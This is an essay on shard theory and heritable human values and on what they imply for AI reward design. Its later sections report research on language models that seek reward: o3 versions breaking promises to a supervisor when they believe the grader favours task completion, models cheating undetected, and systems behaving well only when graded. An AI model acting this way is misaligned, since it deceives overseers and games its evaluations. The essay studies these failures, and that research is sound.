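Pope and Turner's shard theory describes an adult's values as a large collection of learned tendencies, or shards. Particular situations activate each shard, and different shards favor different plans. When a toddler drinks juice, for example, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. Soon the sight of a carton is enough to make the toddler reach for it. The toddler has learned a fondness for juice cartons from a reward for sugar that the genome supplies.

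Turner gave the main argument that genes can't hardwire values about learned concepts in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). To hardwire a fear of death, the genome would have to connect the neurons that represent death to a fear circuit. But children acquire the concept of death at different ages and in different forms, and the neurons that end up representing it probably differ from person to person. Genes can't specify a connection from neurons whose location depends on what someone later learns.

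The cells at the back of the eye, by contrast, are in a predictable place. Turner has no objection to a genetic circuit that detects cute faces from these cells' signals and triggers a reward. But he doubts that any genetic circuit detects when people are thinking about their family, about cheating on a partner or about somebody's status. If he is right, genes can influence how much people care about such things only indirectly.

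One possible answer is that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same position relative to the visual areas, where a genetically specified circuit could connect to it. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind have a very different layout. The circuit would connect to the wrong place, yet blind people care about others.

The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or more than 16,000 per bit. But a fear of death might take up very little of the genome, just as a short computer program can draw an enormous picture if the picture has a pattern. The genome's limited size also supports the idea that people learn most of the detail in their brains, but it doesn't show that they learn any particular value.

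Turner has become less sure. In 2022 he estimated a 3% to 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised the estimate to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a technique that lets programmers confine what an artificial neural network learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network. If genes can do something similar, they could influence where a concept forms and then connect a reward to that place.

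### Reaching a concept through the senses and the body

Other researchers suggested easier ways round the problem. Newly hatched chicks follow any large moving thing that stays close to them, which is normally their mother. Jacob Cannell, who had earlier argued that nearly all mental abilities are learned, thinks the brain makes wide use of crude inborn detectors that respond to something that usually accompanies the right concept. As the chick learns to recognise its mother, the learned circuit becomes active at the same time as the detector and gradually replaces it. Cannell extends the idea to sexual attraction, empathy and jealousy.

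Pope and Turner accept imprinting because it starts from something the senses can detect. Turner doubts that such a signal exists for more abstract concepts. He tried to think of one that would reliably accompany being cheated, such as the bodily signs of anger, and found every candidate implausible.

In the discussion of Turner's essay, a commenter called Jan made a different objection, that animals were regulating hunger, danger and mating through body chemistry long before the cortex evolved. The cortex receives signals about these states and learns to predict them. When you think about a menacing stranger with a knife, the thought sets off the old alarm system because your brain has learned what such strangers do to your body. The genome doesn't have to locate the concept of a menacing stranger, since learning ties it to a bodily state that genes already define.

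Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract ideas. He also couldn't see how it would produce love for one's family.

Genes might also influence what people notice. Experiments have given little support to the idea that people learn to fear snakes faster than other things, but babies aged six to nine months do pay more attention to snakes than to elephants, judging by their heart rates. People who notice snakes more often have more chances to learn to fear them. If genes made some people more attentive to snakes than others, fear of snakes would be heritable even if it were always learned.

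### Miller's objections and the replies

Geoffrey Miller, the evolutionary psychologist who had worked with Penke on the genetics of personality, criticised shard theory in October 2022. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory and argued that behaviour genetics contradicts it, especially its assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random.

His central point was that values are heritable. Besides political and religious attitudes, he listed food preferences, sexual jealousy, vegetarianism, investment habits and attitudes to dishonesty. He also cited a 2019 analysis of 476 heritability estimates for animal behaviour, which put the average at .24 and found it as high in invertebrates as in vertebrates.

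Pope was surprised, because he had assumed that genes explain about half the variation in people's values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Turner compared values to mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors had no use for most mathematics. Genes might affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn. Another commenter pointed out that playing basketball is probably heritable largely because height is.

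These replies are convincing. People's willingness to take a new vaccine is heritable too, and nobody thinks evolution hardwired it. If anything, shard theory predicts that values will be heritable, since genes influence people's surroundings and, according to the theory, surroundings shape what people learn to want.

Miller answered that a theory can treat the mind as a blank slate either by assuming that genes specify little of the brain's wiring or by ignoring what our values evolved to do. He thought the second was the bigger problem with shard theory, because it starts from what genes can wire up instead of from the problems our ancestors had to solve. That is a reasonable objection to the theory's method, but heritability does little to support it, because if Tooby and Cosmides are right, the values that mattered most for survival should vary least between people.

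Miller also argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. Instead, the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Traits such as sexual jealousy and parenting style don't appear until puberty or parenthood.

Byrnes found the rise in heritability with age unsurprising, because people need time to discover what suits them. He added that the reward function also changes with age through development rather than learning, as when sex drive increases at puberty. Turner saw nothing in shard theory that requires everyone to have the same reward circuits at every age. The rise also isn't universal, since Miller's own source on personality reports slight declines with age, and the evidence on political attitudes in adolescents and young adults is mixed.

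Miller used evidence from brain scans to try to directly refute the assumption about random circuits. Twin and DNA studies have found genetic influences on structure and connections throughout the cortex, including the connections among 39 cortical regions. Over 80% of genes are active in at least one of 190 mapped brain structures.

Byrnes replied that the cortex is assumed to be *locally* random. He agrees that genes determine the large-scale wiring, and thinks this biases each region towards learning certain kinds of pattern. Turner similarly argued that genes can influence which areas get more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, without containing instructions for recognising a dog. Miller still thought that gene activity in the cortex was far too intricate to call random, and said he had never met a neuroscientist or behaviour geneticist who held that view.

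The scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they show which regions are strongly connected but can't show whether a particular circuit inside a region existed before any learning.

Miller's most basic objection was that evolution does not require a mechanism for scanning the finished brain. Genes build hearts, spines and retinas without one. Variants that build a slightly better heart become more common. If genes could build only what they could locate afterwards, he argued, no complex organ could have evolved.

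Pope and a commenter named Charlie both thought this missed the point. Turner's argument concerns how a brain develops in one lifetime, while Miller was describing how genes spread over many generations. Everybody in the discussion accepted that evolution can favour people who avoid dying. They wanted to know what the favoured genes do inside a growing child. A baby is born with a blink reflex, but not with a fear of death or a desire for dollar bills.

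Miller responded that nobody understands how genes build a finger either, and that the difficulty of imagining how genes could code for a fear of death is not evidence that they don't. He gave the example of jumping spiders, whose extra eyes detect predators approaching from behind and, in a sense, build a fear of death into the spider's body.

The comparison with organs is weaker than it looks. Genes that build a circuit for fearing the idea of death would have to connect it to that idea, whose location in the brain depends on what the animal has learned. Genes that build a spine don't have this problem. Neither do those that build a spider's eyes, because the eyes respond to movement and the spider needs no idea of death.

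Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "fear of death". Miller meant everything that helps an animal stay alive, while Turner meant a reaction to the thought of dying. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, and concluded that the two agreed on most points. Miller didn't claim that genes specify individual synapses. He thought that genes produce reliable adaptations by relying on regular features of the world. Lungs, for example, need oxygen to grow properly, but he thought it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air.

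### How learned values can be heritable

Byrnes believes both that personality is substantially heritable and that people learn their goals through reinforcement learning (RL). In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that the second belief naturally leads to the first. People differ genetically in their reward functions, and they learn throughout their lives by trying out different friends, jobs, places and ideas and keeping whatever feels most appealing. Identical twins have very similar reward functions, so they tend to settle into similar ways of living.

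This account explains why genes can matter even though no gene refers to the thing a person values. Byrnes says he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, among thousands of other things. There is no gene for liking the Charles River, but there are probably genes that affect his sense of beauty. Experience matters too, since he would like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss there.

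Byrnes thinks that even if children learn their values from rewards, parents control too little of the reward to choose those values. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get a small thrill from them 3,000 times a day, always at exactly the right moment to strengthen the thought. Parents might praise obedience a few times a day, but they can't see what the child is thinking, and the child may not enjoy the praise.

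He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that childhood learning lasts forever. Regional accents and some phobias persist, but parents' influence on personality mostly fades, and most Americans who once opposed gay marriage changed their minds. One commenter objected that there are too many ways to live for anyone to try them all in a lifetime, so where people start may still affect where they end up. Party and religious affiliation, which families strongly influence, fit this objection well.

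The ten-year study of Danish twins is some evidence against Byrnes's account, because genes didn't help explain how adults' ideology changed. A bigger problem, which Byrnes acknowledges, is that he explains how a political value could be both learned and heritable, but not how any actual political value comes about. He imagines a girl named Alice whose reward function predisposes her to find authoritarian ideas attractive. She never hears them in her sheltered childhood, but they appeal to her as soon as she hears them as an adult. Byrnes doesn't know what kind of reward function could do that. He also doesn't know what could make defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, although he thinks the question has an answer and is working on it.

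Values can be heritable without heritable differences in reward. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that a small, weak person has more reason to learn fear than a strong person with the same reward function. This would be a learned version of reactive heritability.

### The same genes and the opposite attitude

A toy case shows how little of this a heritability estimate can detect. Suppose that people differ in threat sensitivity for purely genetic reasons, and that a country is debating whether everyone should carry an identity card. The government presents the cards as protection against terrorists. Let T be threat sensitivity, and let both T and the attitude have a variance of 1:

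attitude = .7 × T + noise

heritability = .7² = .49

The noise differs at random even between twins and accounts for the other .51 of the variance, so identical twins correlate at .49 and fraternal twins at .245.

In a neighbouring country with the same mix of genes, people see the cards as a weapon for a dangerous government. Now the most threat-sensitive people are the most opposed:

attitude = −.7 × T + noise

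heritability = (−.7)² = .49

Squaring removes the minus sign, and because both twins have it, their correlations don't change either. The table adds a third country, where hardly anyone connects the cards with danger. The middle column gives the chance that someone one standard deviation above average in threat sensitivity supports the cards more than the average citizen does.

| How people see identity cards | Chance of above-average support | Heritability |
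| --- | --- | --- |
| As protection (.7) | 84% | .49 |
| As the danger (−.7) | 16% | .49 |
| As mostly unrelated to danger (.1) | 54% | .01 |

Heritability here measures how closely people associate the cards with danger. It doesn't depend on which side of the debate the danger is on.

If a researcher pooled twins from the first two countries in equal numbers, the estimate would still be .49, because both members of each pair live in the same country. But a researcher who searched for the relevant genes among unrelated people in the pooled sample would find none, because the effects in the two countries cancel out. If identical twins were separated at birth and one was raised in each country, their attitudes would correlate at −.49.

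Genes that specified approval of identity cards could also produce a heritability of .49 in the first two countries, but the separated twins would then correlate at +.49. A reversal like the one in the toy case would therefore be strong evidence against genetic specification of the attitude. It would be much weaker evidence against specification of a broader value, because people who had inherited a concern for security itself would also support the cards in one country and oppose them in the other.

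### Evidence that could separate the two models

Heritability estimates can't show whether genes specify a value or only the rewards from which people learn it. In either case, heritability could be anywhere from zero to one, depending on how much people's genes and surroundings vary. A rise in heritability with age doesn't distinguish the two either, because inborn values could mature late and learned values could take years to develop.

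Cases where a concept and its usual signs do not occur together are more informative. Most people feel no sexual attraction to their siblings, and evolution has an obvious reason to favour that. As Cannell notes, this aversion depends on growing up together, and siblings raised apart can be attracted to each other. If genes could tie the aversion to the concept of a sibling, it should appear whenever people know that they are related. This suggests that the genome relies on childhood familiarity as a sign of kinship. A value that followed a concept even without any of its usual signs would be evidence for Miller's side.

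Newborn babies offer another test, because if the cortex learns from scratch, any useful behaviour that a baby hasn't had time to learn must come from other parts of the brain. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* cites a 2023 review which concludes that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But experiments on infants are hard to interpret. For decades researchers have disagreed about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out theirs. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb.

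Neuroscientists could also look for the circuits directly. Byrnes expects every part of the cortex to run roughly the same learning algorithm with different settings, partly because its three-layered and six-layered regions blend into each other gradually. A cortical circuit that responded to other people's status before a child had any experience of status would count seriously against his model. The model would gain considerable support if researchers traced differences in a value such as respect for authority to particular cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and found that the same cells led to different values in people with different upbringings.

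## What heritable human values imply for the design of AI systems

If people's inherited reward settings shape their adult values more than their upbringing does, an AI system's values might depend more on its reward function than on the examples and instructions its developers give it. Byrnes comes closest to making this argument. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he calls inherited differences in reward a major reason adult preferences are heritable. He has also pointed out that AI developers, unlike parents, can design the reward however they like.

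Turner disputes the inference, arguing that reward strengthens whatever a system was doing when the reward arrived, and that the system need not end up pursuing reward or whatever the reward was meant to encourage. Miller objects for a different reason. He thinks evolution gave people many specialised adaptations, which a few simple rewards could hardly replace.

### Variation between people and copies of one model

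Heritability concerns differences between people, but copies of an AI model all have the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In a twin-style analysis of a million copies, the reward function would explain none of the variation in their answers, which would come from the prompts and from chance. The reward function could still have influenced every answer, just as genes cause people to grow two arms even though the number of arms is hardly heritable.

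Models from different companies vary, but companies with different reward functions also use different training text and instructions. A researcher who compared only the finished models couldn't separate these influences.

The human evidence also covers a narrow range of rewards and upbringings. People's reward functions are presumably all variations on one design, and most twin studies compare ordinary homes in rich countries. Developers can choose from a much wider range of both rewards and data. Suppose a one-point change in either has the same effect on some value. If rewards and data vary equally, each explains half of the variation in that value. If the data vary three times as widely as the rewards, the data explain 90% of it, because variance grows with the square of the spread.

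The inference also assumes that people mainly inherit their reward settings, but they could also inherit differences in how they learn. A commenter on Miller's essay on shard theory noted that artificial networks have many settings besides reward, such as how fast each part learns, and that brains probably vary in similar ways. If such differences explain much of the heritability of values, developers should pay as much attention to how a system learns as to what earns it a reward.

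### What parents and developers control

According to Byrnes, parents control too little of a child's reward to choose the child's values. Developers can control much more of a model's reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a small experiment in which each training run included 12,800 scored answers. Unlike a parent's praise, these scores always work as rewards, because the training algorithm uses them to adjust the model.

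A developer's reward is therefore more like a child's inborn reward function than like praise. Developers also choose the examples, so in effect they act as both the genome and the parents. Byrnes thinks that if developers could read an AI's thoughts perfectly and reward exactly the right ones, they would eventually get a system with the values they wanted.

Nobody can yet determine what an AI model is aiming for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model that aims to satisfy its developers and one that aims to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its output, behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, the reasoning mentioned graders in 30–32% of cases, but the final action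 was aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Developers can also look inside the model. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a model with two billion weights while it learned to solve school mathematics problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, while those associated with wrong answers became less active. Because a feature's meaning can shift as a model learns, the researchers froze the layers that produced the features, which they acknowledge may be impractical in real training.

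### Values that a model has before any reward

A baby has a reward function from birth, whereas a language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the later stages as techniques that make this base model more useful. Developers train it on examples, on people's preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Before these stages begin, the model can already imitate many kinds of people, with many different values.

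Reinforcement learning may do little more than choose among behaviors a model has already learned. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), it can teach a model which strategies from its original training data to use for which problems, and this selection sometimes matters more than improving the strategies themselves. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that a reward function can only evaluate the motives a model actually tries.

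A model's starting point can also determine which of several equally rewarded strategies it learns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, calls one such effect "rich-get-richer dynamics". Suppose a model uses strategy A in 10% of its attempts, B in 1% and C in the other 89%. A and B always earn the reward, and C never does. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, training reinforces a successful strategy in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so it initially reinforces A ten times as strongly as B.

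| Strategy | Earns the reward | Share at the start | Share when 99% of attempts succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Always | 10% | 98.6% |
| B | Always | 1% | 0.4% |
| C | Never | 89% | 1% |

Suppose a model sometimes solves problems honestly and sometimes cheats in a way the grader misses. It ends up with whichever behavior was more common at the start of training, even though the reward function is the same in both cases.

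Experiments with real models also suggest that the starting point matters. OpenAI found that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved its behaviour on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker results with two models from other developers. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

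### A twin study with models

Developers can run an experiment on AI that nobody could run on children. They can train models with every combination of several reward functions and datasets, repeat each combination with different random seeds (the numbers that determine chance events in training), and measure the values of the finished models. Models that differ only in their seeds are the counterpart of identical twins, and the differences between their values correspond to the non-shared environment.

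Suppose that researchers try two reward functions and two datasets, and score the finished models for caution. The table gives made-up averages across seeds.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Reward function 2 | 30 | 60 |

The four scores average 30. The two reward functions average 15 and 45, which gives a variance of 15², or 225. The datasets average 20 and 40, which gives a variance of 100. If the two effects just added up, the four scores would be 5, 25, 35 and 55. Each score differs from this by 5, so the interaction contributes a variance of 25. If differences between seeds add another 50, the total variance is 400, of which the reward function accounts for 56%, the data 25%, the interaction 6% and the seed 13%.

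Twin researchers have to infer these quantities from the resemblance between relatives, and their formulas hide some of the interaction. Here, the researchers control each cause directly. The percentages would still depend on which reward functions and datasets they chose, but they could report the effects instead of the percentages. Switching to the second reward function adds 20 points with dataset 1 and 40 points with dataset 2.

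The closest studies so far vary one ingredient at a time. Soubki and colleagues kept the reward function fixed and varied the data. They gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and rewarded it only for correct answers. The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and other runs had no hints. Each condition had three seeds.

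The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different one. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. At the end of training, hints had almost no effect on the models from the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions.

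The reward function was identical in all these runs and contained nothing about hints, so nobody could have predicted from it alone whether a model would learn to defer to other people's suggestions. But the data alone didn't determine this either. The example question has four options, so following a hint that is right a quarter of the time earns no more reward than guessing, while following one that is right half the time earns more. A model that was already good at arithmetic would have gained less from following hints and might not have acquired the habit.

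Soubki and colleagues explain the result with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read off an answer, such as agreeing with the hint, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = covariance between growth and the trait

"Growth" is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of an answer. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the hint, and that a step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. Agreement then rises from 50% to 60%, an increase equal to the covariance between agreement and growth, (.5 × 1.2) − (.5 × 1), or .10. A trait can spread whenever the reward function favours answers that happen to have it, even if the function doesn't target the trait. In the hint experiment, the equation's predictions were within about .03 of the measured changes, but it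 can't forecast a whole training run because it needs the growth factors from each step.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a model questions, mostly about itself, and let it choose its own reward for each answer, from 0 to 9. He ran this 60 times, with 30 random seeds for each of two ways of asking for the score. Every run started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, so runs that asked for the score in the same way differed only in their seed. The resulting models were all somewhat different. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist and another identified as the "Guardian Angel of China".

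Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the effect of chance. Each model scored itself, and its scoring changed as the model changed, so early chance differences could grow. Differences between seeds might be much smaller with a fixed reward function.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sequences of one or more tasks, using more than 100 training histories, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Such tests can show which goals an agent has learned when several would have earned the same reward in training.

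### Models that aim at the reward itself

Training could also produce a model that cares about reward itself. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They tested for this in versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

They took two copies of the same version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

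| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late copies had gone through the same reinforcement learning, so their past rewards can't explain why one was mostly honest and the other mostly wasn't. o3 seems to have learned from its rewards a tendency to do whatever it predicted would score well, rather than honesty or dishonesty.

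Later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, the researchers also used documents about two parties with conflicting preferences, neither of them a grader. Across 14 coding tests, those documents' influence changed little during training, while that of documents about graders tended to grow. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

This result partly supports the idea that reward matters more than instruction, because the late version usually favoured the grader over its developers when the two conflicted. But it also means a developer can't infer a model's values from the reward function. If a model's goal is to score well, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader, and it may have no reason to behave well when it believes nobody is grading it.

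People don't usually seem to pursue reward in this way. In Byrnes's example, a woman named Carol might expect cocaine to feel wonderful and still find the thought of taking it repellent. On his account, her choice depends on how appealing she finds the thought now, not on how much reward she expects later.

The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

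*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model practises 100 kinds of task equally often. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can help throughout. Reward-seeking could therefore become the stronger habit even if the model rarely does it at first.

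*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general account. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and was tested on several kinds of training. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

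If that is right, a developer could write a sensible reward function for each of a hundred tasks and still get a model whose strongest learned value is to score well, and no single reward function would be the cause.

### Designing a reward function

Byrnes is mainly concerned with what he calls brain-like AGI, a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. It would have broad, human-level abilities and learn from rewards in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. Developers would have to write its reward function, and he hopes they can learn how from the human one. He guesses that describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

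*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that an AI system that learns from rewards could learn its reward function too well. Learning shapes the system's motives to predict reward more and more accurately, including rewards that its developers never meant to give. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the system might discover that it can force people to approve.

Developers could stop the sculpting before it goes that far, but the system would then keep whatever motives it had at that point, including any mistaken ones, and further rewards could no longer correct them. Developers would have to decide which motives to freeze and when.

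The heritability of values gives this programme only limited support. It is consistent with Byrnes's view that small differences in reward can lead to different adult values, but it doesn't identify any component of the human reward function that a developer could copy. Miller also notes that violent crime and sexual coercion are heritable. If inherited differences in reward explain part of this heritability, some reward functions within the normal human range make cruelty more likely, and a slightly inaccurate copy of a good reward function might do the same.

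### Using DNA to infer a person's values

Miller instead thinks that, because values are heritable, an AI system could use genetic data to work out what a particular person values. It could calculate polygenic scores from the person's DNA, take the known values of parents and siblings as a starting point, and use genetic correlations to infer unknown values from known ones. In his 2022 essay, he expects hundreds of millions of people to have their DNA sequenced within a decade or two, and suggests AI companies could ask for this data in their terms of service or offer a discount for it.

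These predictions would be poor. Even the polygenic indices for personality are weak, and nothing suggests that indices for values will soon do much better. An index that explained 5% of the variation in a value would correlate with it at about .22. It would put a person on the correct side of the average 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Asking the person works much better. Judging by the retest error for school prayer in the Virginia survey, two answers from the same person about two years apart should fall on the same side of the average about 83% of the time.

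Relatives' values are more informative than an index, but not by as much as Miller suggests. He writes that an identical twin's values might be highly predictive even if the twins grew up in different cultures. Even an identical twin from the same society is only a rough guide, and in another culture the same temperament could lead to the opposite opinion, as with the identity cards.

The genetic correlations may also add little. They often resemble the ordinary correlations between people's values, which an AI system could learn from surveys without DNA. Genetic data would be most useful when a person can't say what they value, for instance because they are unconscious, but even then their family would probably know more from having talked to them.

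Miller also asks, but does not answer, which values an AI system should follow if a person's stated values differ from those their genes predict. He suggests that the person might have risen above their genetic programming through education, or that propaganda might have alienated them from their real preferences.

A mismatch between a person's values and those predicted by a genetic index is weak evidence that the person has overcome their genetic predispositions or been swayed by propaganda. If an index explains 5% of the variation, people's actual values are spread around its predictions almost as widely as around the average, with a standard deviation 97% as large, so nearly everyone would show a mismatch. The prediction is also estimated from what people with similar DNA have come to value in a particular society, so it doesn't show what a person would want without society's influence.
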